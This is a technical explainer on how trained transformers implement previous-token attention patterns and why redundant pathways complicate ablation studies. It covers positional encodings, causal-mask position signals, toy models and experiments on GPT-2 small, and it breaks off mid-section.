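# Redundant mechanisms behind positional attention in trained transformers

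## What is a positional attention pattern, and when is its mechanism redundant?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most present-day language models, processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and estimates which token comes next at each position. To do this, it must move information between positions, using components called attention heads. A head has a positional attention pattern if it reads from a fixed relative position, such as the token just before the current one, largely regardless of which tokens are there. A trained network can contain redundant mechanisms for such a pattern, meaning that each would produce it without the others. This redundancy complicates attempts to explain a network by removing parts of it, because a part with a working duplicate appears to do nothing when only that part is removed.

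### Inside a transformer layer

The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector begins the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers to use unless something deletes it. A standard layer first adds the output of its attention heads, which carries information between positions, and then the output of a small feed-forward network, which transforms each position separately.

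The heads in a layer run side by side, each with its own weights. From the residual stream at every position a head computes a query, a key and a value, three shorter vectors. To settle how much position $i$ reads from position $j$, it takes the dot product of the query at $i$ and the key at $j$ and divides by a constant. The result is the attention score $s_{ij}$. The causal mask then rules out all later positions, since a model that is supposed to predict the next token must not read it in advance. Softmax turns the remaining scores in each row into positive weights that sum to one:

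$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The table of these weights is the attention pattern. The head uses the weights to average the value vectors, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe these steps as the canonical form in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and note that models such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use variants of it.

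If a head at "on" in "the cat sat on" computes a score of 1 for "the", 1 for "cat", 6 for "sat" and 2 for "on" itself, the exponentials are about 2.7, 2.7, 403 and 7.4. "Sat" therefore gets 97% of the weight, and the head copies little to "on" besides the value vector of "sat". This one row doesn't show that the pattern is positional, because the head might favour verbs. But if the head also puts most of its weight on "cat" when the current word is "sat", and on "ran" when the current word is "to" in "my dog ran to", then the pattern is positional and this is a previous-token head. Real heads are less exact. In a two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, one first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the token two back.

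*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known use of copying the previous token. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a previous-token head copies information about the first "cat" into the residual stream at "sat". At the second "cat", a head in a later layer forms a query that matches positions whose preceding token was "cat", so it attends to "sat" and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. This later head is called an induction head. Together, the two heads can continue any repeated phrase, even one made of random tokens. The mechanism needs two layers because the later head's keys must contain what the earlier head wrote.

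Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, found this wiring in the weights of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 heads. For each of three induction heads, Li ranked all heads in earlier layers by how strongly their output overlaps with what the induction head's matching step reads. Head 11 of layer 4, the model's main previous-token head, came first all three times, among 60 or 72 candidates. Li then removed the part of the previous-token head's score computation that makes a pair's score depend on which of the two vectors supplies the query. The loss on repeated sequences rose by about half.

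That effect is clear but far from a collapse, and it has several possible explanations. The rest of the head's score may still favour the previous token to some degree, other heads may supply the same information, or later components may have compensated for the damage. Telling these apart requires a definition of redundancy based on measurements.

### Four measurements

The measurements rely on ablation, which is removing or replacing a component's contribution to measure its effect. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output, or its output on an unrelated text. An experimenter can also ablate only a head's attention pattern. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes doing this by replacing the head's attention weights with equal weights over all visible tokens, which leaves the causal mask in place.

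A pathway is a chain of components and weights that contributes to an attention pattern. To test whether two separately removable pathways, A and B, are redundant, an experimenter takes a measure of performance, such as the attention weight a head puts on the previous token, with both pathways in place, with only A, with only B, and with neither. The pathways are redundant if each alone performs nearly as well as both together and the pattern disappears when both are removed. The pattern depends on both pathways if removing either one weakens it markedly.

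In this constructed example, ten tokens are visible, and every score is zero except for what A and B add to the previous token's score. Each entry is the attention weight on the previous token after softmax.

| Addition to the score | Both | A alone | B alone | Neither | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A adds 6, B adds 6 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.10 | Redundant |
| A adds 2, B adds 2 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | Shared load |
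| 6, but only if both are present | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Both necessary |
| A adds 6, B adds nothing | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Only A works |

In both the redundant pair and the load-sharing pair, two contributions add to the attention score, and the pairs differ only in how large those contributions are. Softmax saturates, so once a score is far enough above the others, raising it further hardly changes the attention weight. Two pathways that share the load can therefore become redundant during training just because their contributions grow.

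Whether two pathways count as redundant also depends on what one measures, so any claim of redundancy should come with the measure used. The two pathways that each add 6 to the score are redundant when measured by attention weight, but they share the load when measured by score, because removing either one halves the total. The same difficulty arises in the biology of motor control, where *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) argues that two structures have the same function only relative to an output, which the observer chooses.

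Calling pathways A and B redundant requires measuring the pattern with both removed, a step people often skip. *INCRT* (2026) cites as evidence of redundancy a translation model from which Voita and colleagues could remove 38 of 48 heads with a loss of 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard score for translation quality. This shows that the model can do without those heads, but not that they duplicated anything, since removing heads that contributed nothing would give the same result. If the pattern survives the loss of both A and B, there is a third pathway.

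Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, draw nearly the same distinctions using logic gates. Inputs to a component form an OR gate if any one of them suffices, an AND gate if all are necessary, and an ADDER gate if their effects sum. They sorted connections in GPT-2 small into these types and removed one or two at a time. Removing a single OR connection barely changed the output. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. These results partly follow from the sorting method, which itself used the effects of interventions on connections. The task was also different, since the model had to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The results therefore show that the categories fit a trained transformer, but not that its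 positional patterns are of the OR type.

Self-repair is harder to separate from redundancy. It is a change in later components that partly makes up for a component removed during a forward pass (one run of the network over a text). *The Hydra Effect* (2023) offers a stylised model in which the output is $y = x + f$. The component $x$ carries a value $u$. The later component $f$ adds nothing while $x$ is intact but supplies $u$ when $x is removed. This model produces the four results that define redundancy: the output is $u$ with both components intact, $u$ with only $x$ removed, $u$ with only $f$ removed, and zero with both removed.

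So the experimenter has to repeat one of the measurements, this time removing A while holding B at the output it had in the intact network. The pattern survives if B was already contributing, but fails if B only starts contributing after A is removed, because B's output in the intact network was nothing. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use a related comparison of the model's predictions. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token (the raw number from which the model computes that token's probability), and ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. Then the rest of the network has made up 0.3. They found such repair for many individual heads in several model families, though it was incomplete and varied a great deal from token to token. Because they measured what heads contribute to the prediction, their results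 don't show how far networks repair an attention pattern.

The ability to learn a substitute mechanism can also be mistaken for redundancy. Li trained small two-layer models from scratch while penalising one or another part of the score computation that normally gives attention its direction. Every model learned the same capability another way, though it took significantly longer. Several mechanisms can evidently produce this capability, but a network that learns one because another is penalised may contain only the one it learned.

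### Terms, heads and chains

Redundancy can occur at three levels, and an ablation at one level may reveal nothing about the others.

The smallest level at which redundancy can occur is a single head's attention score. The query and key are both computed from the residual stream, which is a sum, so their product expands into many terms: position with position, token content with token content, an earlier head's output with either of these, and so on. Two of these terms may each favour the previous token strongly enough to produce the pattern on its own. Ablating the whole head removes both, so it cannot show that there were two. Deleting one term from the score itself avoids the problem of self-repair, because neither term is computed after the other.

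Separate heads can also have the same pattern. Elhage and colleagues note that a head may give a certain token no weight simply because another head already attends to it and performs the same role, which makes any one head's weights hard to interpret in isolation. But heads with matching patterns are not necessarily redundant, because where a head reads is separable from what it copies. Two previous-token heads might copy different properties of the previous token. Whether they are redundant depends on which properties a later head uses, so a test of redundancy has to measure that later head's performance. Measuring either head's weight on the previous token would not work, because two heads in the same layer do not affect each other's patterns.

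The largest level is chains of heads across layers. A head that reads one token back, followed by another that does the same, can carry information from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw previous-token heads but not heads that attend two tokens back, and they suggest that such chains may already supply whatever information is useful from that position. A network with both the chain and a direct two-back head would have two pathways to the same information. They also note a second possible algorithm for induction in models whose residual stream contains position vectors. But if two chains run through the same previous-token head, ablating that head breaks both.

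### Superposition, circuits and the pressures of training

Redundancy, in which several components serve one function, is easily confused with superposition, which is nearly the opposite: one set of components serves many functions. According to the superposition hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues describe it, a network's hidden vectors encode many more features than they have dimensions, so the features must be represented by directions that are only nearly perpendicular. They stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts are common but can also arise in other ways. Ablating a shared component also damages other functions, which can exaggerate its importance for the function under study, while ablating a redundant component understates its importance. A single head can be both shared and redundant.

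A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the explanation of a behaviour. It is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the network is ablated. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest faithful circuit needs only one connection from each OR gate, so when a mechanism is redundant, a faithful circuit can omit half of it.

Spare pathways use weights and space in the residual stream, so one might expect training to remove them. The most direct pressure to do so is weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step, so that a weight that does nothing to lower the loss gradually approaches zero.

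Even without weight decay, training is biased towards some solutions over others of equal loss. This bias is called implicit regularisation. Suppose we use gradient descent to find two numbers $a$ and $b$ that sum to 2, starting with both at zero. The gradient is the same for both numbers at every step, so they stay equal and end at (1, 1), even though (2, 0) would fit just as well.

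## Through which pathways can a transformer attend by position?

A head's attention pattern depends only on its scores and the causal mask, so a preference for the previous token must come from one or the other. Most transformers have a position encoding, which is designed to add position information to the scores. Position information can also enter without an encoding, because the mask lets each token see a different number of predecessors and earlier layers leave traces of this difference in the residual stream.

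### Learned position embeddings

In GPT-2, training fits a vector $p_i$ for every position $i$, and the network adds it to the embedding $e_i$ of the token at that position. Let $W$ be the product of a head's query and key matrices, including the constant divisor. In the first layer, the score is then a sum of four terms:

$$s_{ij} = (e_i + p_i)^\top W (e_j + p_j) = e_i^\top W e_j + e_i^\top W p_j + p_i^\top W e_j + p_i^\top W p_j$$

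*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) writes out this expansion. In the order above, the terms are called content-to-content, content-to-position, position-to-content and position-to-position. These names come from *DeBERTa* (2020), which introduced the language model of that name. Real models also normalise the residual stream before attention. This rescales each vector, and so each term, but the expansion still has the same four terms.

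Adding the same number to every score in a row doesn't change the softmax output. A term can therefore favour the previous token only if it varies with $j$, and to do so in every row it must also vary with $i$. Only the position-to-position term depends on both positions and on no token. The content-to-position term can raise the score of the fifth position when the query token is "cat", but "cat" can appear anywhere, so this doesn't help to find the position just before it. The position-to-content term raises the scores of certain tokens at certain query positions. The content-to-content term doesn't depend on order, but on ordinary text it can imitate a previous-token head by matching words that often appear side by side, such as "York" with "New".

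Suppose the position vectors are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. If $W = c \sum_m p_m p_{m-1}^\top$, the position-to-position term equals $c$ for the previous token and zero for every other token. This takes about as many dimensions as there are positions, while a single head usually works in 64 or 128. With the fixed sine and cosine vectors of the original transformer, $W$ can use fewer dimensions by rotating each sine-cosine pair by one step, which makes the term a sum of cosines that all peak at the previous token. With learned vectors, the term does not automatically depend on distance alone, so the model has to learn this during training.

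Many models also add a constant vector, called a bias, to each query and key. Elhage and colleagues note that one can treat a bias as an extra dimension of the residual stream that always equals one. The key bias contributes only amounts that are constant along a row, which cancel. The query bias $b_Q$ adds two terms that matter (leaving out the constant divisor):

$$b_Q^\top W_K e_j + b_Q^\top W_K p_j$$

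The part with $e_j$ favours certain tokens everywhere. The part with $p_j$ ranks the positions in the same order in every row, but it can still help find the previous token because the causal mask hides later positions. If this part rises by $m$ from each position to the next, the current token has the highest visible score, the previous token comes next, and each further step back divides the attention weight by $e^m$. ALiBi, an encoding that subtracts $m(i-j)$ from every score, produces the same pattern, because $mi$ is constant along the row. Anything that suppressed the current token would turn this preference for recent tokens into a previous-token pattern. With $m = 3$, the previous token would get about 95% of the weight. But the term would have to rise by about 3,000 over GPT-2's 1,024 positions, so a real bias is more likely to rise gently.

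These contributions add in the attention score, so they multiply in the attention weight, since the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) uses this to split the weights of GPT-2's first-layer heads into a position factor and a content factor.

### Rotary position encoding

Llama 3, Gemma 7B and many other models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which adds nothing to the residual stream. Within each head, RoPE cuts the query and the key into two-dimensional chunks and rotates each chunk by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the standard version, the fastest chunk turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. When the head takes the dot product, only the difference between the two rotations survives. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round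 We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, write the score as

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{l=1}^{d/2} \left(q_i^{(l)}\right)^\top \rho(g_l)^{\,j-i}\, k_j^{(l)}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query, $g_l$ is the angle by which chunk $l$ turns per token and $\rho(g_l)$ is the corresponding rotation. Position therefore modulates the comparison of contents instead of adding a separate term to it, a difference that *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) stresses.

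A purely positional term appears if queries and keys have a component that is the same for every token. Split each query into a constant part $\bar q$ and a remainder that depends on the token, and split each key likewise into $\bar k$ and a remainder. The score again expands into four terms. Three of them contain a remainder and so depend on at least one token. The product of the two constant parts is

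$$\bar s_{ij} = \sum_{l=1}^{d/2} A_l \cos\big(g_l (i-j) + \varphi_l\big)$$

where $A_l$ is the product of the lengths of the two constant chunks and $\varphi_l$ is the angle of the query chunk minus that of the key chunk. The only variable left is the offset $i-j$. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, derive this formula for heads whose queries and keys are nearly identical across tokens. The constant part can come from a bias or from a direction that all token embeddings share, which is where they locate it in the models they studied.

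To attend to the previous token, the head needs $\varphi_l = -g_l$. Every term then becomes $A_l \cos(g_l(i-j-1))$, which peaks at an offset of one. With a single chunk that turns by 1 radian per token, the previous token scores $A$, while the current token and the token two back score $0.54A$. The token seven back scores $0.96A$ because the rotation has almost completed a full turn. Chunks with other speeds separate these two highest scores, but the slowest ones hardly help, since one step changes their cosine by only about five billionths. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with RoPE can put arbitrarily close to all of its weight on the previous token, up to any fixed text length. They also found heads in Gemma 7B that closely resemble their construction.

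### Position from the causal mask

Haviv, Ram and colleagues trained language models with no position encoding and found them competitive with standard ones (*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, 2022). They conjectured that the causal mask makes up for the missing encoding, because a network might infer a token's position from the number of tokens that token can attend to. The tenth token, for example, can attend to ten tokens.

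Kazemnejad and colleagues gave explicit weights that would let a transformer attend by position. A first-layer head gives every visible token the same score, so at position $i$ each gets the weight $1/i$. The head's value is 1 for a special token that starts every text and 0 for all others, so its output is also $1/i$. The feed-forward network converts $1/i$ into $i$ and writes it to the residual stream. A head in a later layer then forms the query $(1, -i)$ and the key $(j, 1)$, whose dot product is $j - i$. This score is highest at the current token and falls by one with each step back, a linear penalty like ALiBi's.

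A head can also attend to the previous token this way, because their proof lets the feed-forward network write any function of position. If the network writes both $j$ and $j^2$ at each position $j$, a later head can use the query $(2(i-1), -1)$ at position $i$ and the key $(j, j^2)$ at position $j$. The score is then $2(i-1)j - j^2 = (i-1)^2 - (i-1-j)^2$. The first term on the right doesn't depend on $j$, so the score is highest at $j = i-1$.

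Training may not find such weights, even though they exist. Between positions 1,000 and 1,001, $1/i$ changes by about a millionth, and the feed-forward network has to convert that into a full step. Barbero and colleagues consider it a practical limitation that the proof relies on the universal approximation theorem, by which a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) also describes the $1/i$ signal as weaker than what position embeddings provide.

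The start token is essential as well. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that if a text consists of one token repeated throughout, every head in a transformer without position encoding attends uniformly, and the output is the same at every position. The average of ten identical vectors equals the average of five hundred, so it doesn't depend on how many tokens there are. Barbero and colleagues also use repetition to prove that no single head without position encoding can attend to the previous token on every input. Where the same token occurs twice, the head computes the same key both times and must give the two occurrences equal attention. Kazemnejad's network avoids this limitation because it has an earlier layer and a start token that differs from the rest.

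Researchers disagree about what training does in practice. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the attention patterns of trained models and found that models without a positional encoding most resembled those with T5's relative encoding, which learns a number for each range of distances between tokens and adds it to the attention score. However, they measured the similarity of two models by the most similar pair of heads in each layer, and similar patterns can come from different mechanisms.

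Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, argue that the mask only favours the start of the text and does not simulate a position encoding. It favours the start, they argue, because early tokens reach later ones by more routes. In an example with three tokens, uniform attention and no residual stream, the third token's vector draws equally on all three tokens after one layer. After two layers, 61% of it comes from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from the third, because the second and third vectors already contained some of the first. Wu and colleagues prove that, in a similarly simplified network with bounded weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added.

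Wu and colleagues tested whether the causal mask simulates a positional encoding, using small networks with two attention layers. Each network was given eight labelled items and had to label a ninth by finding an item of the same class. In training, the match was either the first or the last of the eight, with equal probability. Networks with a sinusoidal or rotary encoding learned a bias towards both ends, but networks with only the causal mask learned a bias towards the start. They argue that if the mask simulated an encoding, these networks should have learned the bias towards the end too.

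This is good evidence that the mask cannot generally replace a position encoding, but it does not refute Kazemnejad's construction, because the networks had no feed-forward network between their attention layers to convert $1/i$ into $i$, and their sequences had no start token. Other small networks do learn exact positions without an encoding. In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) trained six-layer networks that reached more than 90% accuracy on tasks such as reversing a number of up to sixteen digits or reporting where a digit first occurs. The prompts for those two tasks began with fixed characters such as "rev(", which could have served as a start token. So the mask can probably provide more than a bias towards the start, if the rest of the network can process the information.

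### Similarity of nearby embeddings

Zuo and colleagues propose that such networks can find positions without counting, by using the similarity between the vectors at nearby positions. Suppose a first-layer head attends uniformly, so its output at each position is the average of all value vectors so far, and suppose those value vectors are perpendicular and equally long. The averages at positions 9 and 10 share nine value vectors, while those at positions 2 and 10 share only two. For $j \le i$, the cosine of the angle between the averages at $j$ and $i$ is $\sqrt{j/i}$, which is 0.95 for positions 9 and 10 and 0.45 for positions 2 and 10.

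A later head could in principle use this to attend to nearby tokens, but only if the network normalises the vectors first. Earlier averages have a smaller cosine with the current position's average, but they are also longer, and the two effects cancel exactly. The plain dot product is therefore the same for every visible position. Standard transformers apply layer normalisation before attention, which removes the difference in length.

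Even then, similarity is highest at the current token, so something else has to suppress that token to produce a previous-token pattern. The signal also gets weaker later in the text. At position 10, the previous token's cosine similarity is 0.05 higher than that of the token before it, but at position 100 it is only 0.005 higher. A head would therefore need much larger weights to single out the previous token late in a text than early on.

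Zuo and colleagues measured how often a position's vector is more similar to the vector at the nearer of two earlier positions than to the one at the farther. Chance would give about 50%. In untrained networks, the rate was close to 50% for the token embeddings and 97% to 99% after one attention layer. In trained networks, it was 80% to 95% after the first layer and 76% to 85% after the sixth. The effect disappeared without the causal mask. It also largely disappeared when the initial weights were ten times their usual size, presumably because attention was then far from uniform.

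Chi and colleagues had earlier proposed that the information lies in the variance of each vector, which shrinks as the average takes in more tokens. In trained networks, variance ordered the positions less reliably than cosine similarity did. After the fifth layer of the number-reversing network, it put 53% of pairs in the right order, compared with 82%. Zuo and colleagues also trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict a token's position from each signal, and cosine similarity worked better in almost every layer. Neither signal allowed perfect predictions, although some networks solved their tasks perfectly. A successful probe shows that information about position is present, but doesn't show that any head uses it.

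### Signals from earlier heads

A later head gets both the count and the running averages from what an earlier head wrote to the residual stream. Earlier heads can pass on position in other ways too. Elhage and colleagues describe such connections with virtual weights, which are the product of the matrix one component uses to write to the residual stream and the matrix a later one uses to read from it. Each earlier output adds a term to both the query and the key, so the number of terms in the score grows quickly. In a network with twelve heads per layer, the residual stream is a sum of 15 terms when it reaches the second layer: two embeddings, twelve head outputs and the output of the first feed-forward network. A second-layer score then expands into 225 terms, not counting those from biases.

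Some of these terms can produce a previous-token pattern. Suppose a first-layer previous-token head copies position vectors, so that the residual stream at position $i$ contains $p_{i-1}$. A later head can match this copy with the original $p_{i-1}$ at the previous position. Its weights don't need to compute the one-position shift, because the earlier head has already done so. But the later head could also have a position-to-position term that computes the shift directly from $p_i$. Two terms in the later head would then raise the attention score for the previous token, and ablating the earlier head would remove only one of them.

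If the earlier head copies token embeddings instead, the later head can attend to tokens that match the copied one, which include the previous token and any earlier occurrences of it. This also works in models with RoPE, which have no position vectors in the residual stream. Those models can still contain other positional signals. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that the vector at the first position has an unusually large norm and affects attention early in the text even without the causal mask.

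### Two toy models

In January 2026, Ziming Liu, in *Sparse attention 2*, trained a tiny transformer to copy the previous token, so that given A and B it should output A. It had one attention layer, no feed-forward network, two-dimensional embeddings and no position encoding. With only one layer, it could not use the count or the similarity of nearby embeddings, since one layer must write these signals before another can read them. The task therefore looked impossible, yet the network learned it, with these query and key matrices:

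$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 13.24 & -3.40 \\ -3.28 & -14.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} -14.03 & 3.56 \\ 3.19 & 13.99 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying them shows what the network had found:

$$W_Q^\top W_K \approx \begin{pmatrix} -196 & 1 \\ 1 & -218 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix is close to $-207$ times the identity, so each score is roughly $-207$ times the dot product of the two token embeddings. Training had also moved the embeddings onto a circle, so they all have the same length. A vector's dot product with itself is then larger than with any other vector on the circle. The minus sign reverses this, so the current token gets the lowest score in its row and the previous token gets most of the weight.

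The network succeeds by suppressing the current token, which leaves only the previous one when two tokens are visible. When four are visible, three are left, and the head cannot identify the most recent of them. Liu estimates that the best perplexity (the exponential of the loss) for a context of $C$ tokens is $(C-2)/(C-1)$ times the vocabulary size. This estimate is rough, because at $C = 2$ it gives zero and perplexity is never below 1. But in a later experiment the network did fail to learn the task with four tokens.

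The attention pattern can fail even on a two-token text. If the text is A A, both tokens get the same score and the head splits its weight evenly between them. The output is still correct because copying either token gives A, so checking only the predictions would not reveal the failure.

For the later experiment, Liu, in *Sparse attention 4*, added learned position embeddings and used a context of four tokens and a vocabulary of 30. Now the network could learn the task reasonably well. The product of its learned matrices was

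$$W_Q W_K^\top = \begin{pmatrix} -0.41 & 1.35 \\ 0.19 & -2.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

Along the direction $s = (1,1)$, the position vector of the previous token had moved to the negative side and those of the other three tokens to the positive side. The value of $s^\top W_Q W_K^\top s$ is the sum of the matrix's four entries, about $-1.1$, so two position vectors $c_i s$ and $c_j s$ contribute $-1.1\, c_i c_j$ to the score. This contribution is positive only when $c_i$ and $c_j$ have opposite signs. Only the previous token's sign differs from the current token's, so the previous token gets the highest score.

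This favours the previous token more strongly when the position vectors are longer. With $c = -1$ for the previous token and $c = 1$ for the rest, the scores are 1.1 and $-1.1$, and the previous token gets 75% of the weight. Doubling the length of every vector quadruples the gap between the scores and raises its weight above 99.9%.

Liu's network solved the task only approximately. It did worse with a larger vocabulary or a longer context, and better with more embedding dimensions. At a high learning rate with 100 tokens, the position vectors still separated, but the token embeddings kept changing places and the loss spiked. The attention pattern can therefore form even when the predictions are poor.

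The task also required a prediction only at the last of the four positions, so the previous token was always the third. A head that had to find the previous token from every position would need more than a single direction. With only one, every pair of neighbouring positions would need opposite signs, so the fourth token would attend to the first as strongly as to the third.

One head could use both of Liu's mechanisms, since the same query and key matrices act on token embeddings and position vectors. In a two-token text with different tokens, either mechanism would suffice if it were strong enough, so the two would be redundant. In a longer text, suppressing the current token would remove only one competitor, and the position term would have to deal with the others. Liu trained the two networks separately, so the experiments do not show that a single network would learn and keep both mechanisms.

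### Where each pathway should fail

An experimenter can tell these pathways apart by choosing inputs that should make one fail but not another. The last column of this table follows from the formulas, not from tests on large trained models.

| Pathway to the previous token | What it reads | Weights it needs | Inputs on which it should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position-to-position term | Position vectors of both tokens | A match between each position vector and the one before it | Texts with shuffled position vectors |
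| Query bias with position vectors | Position vector of the earlier token | A score that rises along the text, plus suppression of the current token | Texts with shuffled position vectors |
| RoPE with constant queries and keys | The offset | Large constant parts in fast-turning chunks, one step out of phase | Texts with a gap in the position numbering between neighbours |
| Count from the causal mask | The uniform weight $1/i$ on a start token | A uniform head, a feed-forward network that converts $1/i$, and a later head | One repeated token with no start token; very long texts |
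| Similarity of nearby embeddings | Overlap between running averages | A nearly uniform early head, a later head that matches similar vectors, and suppression of the current token | One repeated token; positions late in a text |
| Suppression of the current token | Token embeddings | A query-key product close to a negative multiple of the identity | More than two visible tokens; a repeated token |
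| Matching of common word pairs | Token embeddings | High scores for words that often stand together | Random tokens |
| Position vector copied by an earlier head | The copy and the position vectors | An earlier previous-token head, and a later head that matches identical position vectors | Any input on which the earlier head fails |
| Token embedding copied by an earlier head | The copy and the token embeddings | An earlier previous-token head, and a later head that matches identical tokens | Texts in which the previous token also occurs elsewhere; any input on which the earlier head fails |

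## Which pathways does GPT-2 small use to find the previous token?

In August 2023, Adam Yedidia blurred the position embeddings of GPT-2 small and checked whether its previous-token heads still worked. His blog post is early, informal work on a model from 2019, and most of its evidence is single attention patterns, not averages over many texts. But the experiments follow one positional pattern through several layers of a real language model, and later researchers have examined some of the same heads.

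Each diagonal of an attention pattern holds the weights for one distance, such as the current token or the previous token. Yedidia first counted as candidates the heads whose previous-token diagonal had the highest average, and found 69 among the model's 144. This criterion is loose, because a head can meet it while putting nearly all of its weight on the first token of the text. That weight falls on a different diagonal in each row, so it doesn't raise any one diagonal's average much. Such heads are common in GPT-2. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) reports that in layers 4 to 11, the later tokens of a 40-token text put an average of 56% of their weight on the first position. So the count doesn't show that GPT-2 has 69 copies of one mechanism.

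A stricter ranking uses the ratio of the second-highest diagonal average to the highest. L4H11 (head 11 of layer 4, counting both from zero) ranks first by a wide margin, with a ratio of 0.01. L5H6 follows at 0.18, then L2H2 and L3H3 at 0.33. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which splits the output of attention layers into recurring features, also identifies L4H11 as a previous-token head, based on all the features examined for it.

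### Blurring the position embeddings

GPT-2 small has 1,024 position vectors of 768 numbers each. In *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* (2023), Yedidia found that three dimensions capture about 90% of the vectors' variance, and that the vectors lie along a helix in those dimensions.

For the blurring test, Yedidia averaged the position vectors in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions shared one vector. A head that located the previous token only by comparing these vectors could then find the right group but not the right token within it. Yet the attention patterns of L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 hardly changed, and the model could still repeat quoted strings in the right order. When prompted to repeat "apple orange", it gave "apple" a probability above 99% as the first word, and when Yedidia swapped the two words, it gave "orange" an equally high probability. Performance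 started to break down only with groups of about 50 or 100.

Yedidia's explanation is that the causal mask supplies the missing detail. Some early heads attend roughly uniformly to all visible tokens, and what they write changes from each position to the next because one more token has become visible. Let $m_i$ be the average of the position vectors up to position $i$. Then

$$m_i - m_{i-1} = \frac{p_i - m_{i-1}}{i}$$

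$p_i$ is constant within each group of ten, but after the first group the average still changes slightly at every step. Early heads can therefore restore an order that the blurred embeddings no longer contain.

The steps get smaller later in the text, so heads with a shorter reach would give a stronger signal there. GPT-2 has both long-reach and shorter-reach heads. *Positional kernels of attention heads* describes L0H5 as close to uniform and L0H9 as slowly decaying, and *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* identifies six first-layer heads whose attention decays over about 50 tokens. An average over 50 tokens smooths out groups of ten well but not groups of 100. That may explain when the model fails, though this is an inference from the arithmetic that Yedidia did not test.

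### The position signal after the first layers

To see what position information later layers receive, Yedidia gave the model a text of one token repeated 1,024 times, recorded the residual stream at each position and subtracted its mean. The remaining differences can only come from position, and they were almost the same whichever token Yedidia repeated. At layer 2 they also form a helix, in nearly the same three dimensions as the original helix (the angles between the two spaces are 8 to 10 degrees), but the curve is quite different.

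Yedidia then blurred this later signal just before L2H2, again in groups of ten, and this time the head's pattern broke down badly. L2H2 does need precise position information, but it gets it from the embeddings after layers 0 and 1 have processed them. Those layers can restore the detail when the original embeddings are blurred, but not when the blurring happens just before the head.

Two later studies support the distinction between the original embeddings and the reworked signal, although neither tested how a head finds the previous token. Ran-Milo and colleagues studied the attention that GPT-2 puts on the first position. Swapping the original embeddings of the first two positions after the first layer's feed-forward network had run left 99% of this attention, while swapping the versions that the network had transformed left 6%.

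In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) found five heads in layers 1 and 2 that write a second position code to the residual stream. They removed this code from the heads' output and left the original embeddings untouched. The loss rose by 0.0117, compared with 0.0003 when they removed the same directions from layer-1 heads that don't write the code. The effect is small, but it shows that the original embeddings cannot fully replace the second code. The attention patterns that changed most were in layer 2, which contains L2H2.

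Adler and colleagues report that the second code lies mostly outside the space of the original embeddings, whereas Yedidia found nearly the same space before and after. These findings are compatible because Adler and colleagues measured what individual heads add, while Yedidia measured the whole residual stream, which still contains the original embeddings.

Three of the five heads attend mostly to the start token. Its value vector is the same in every row, so these heads can write position only through their attention weight on it. This resembles the construction by Kazemnejad and colleagues, in which the weight on a start token encodes the number of visible tokens. Adler and colleagues instead attribute the weight to the position vector in the query, because a linear function of that vector predicts the weight almost perfectly. But the number of visible tokens is also a smooth function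 of position, so the good fit doesn't rule out a contribution from the mask.

### How the early heads find the previous token

Yedidia worked out the mechanism of L2H2 by looking at its attention scores before the causal mask and softmax. Near the current token, the scores rise with position and keep rising for future tokens, which the mask removes. The current token would then have the highest score, but its score is unusually low, which shows up as a dark line along the main diagonal. This leaves the previous token with the highest score.

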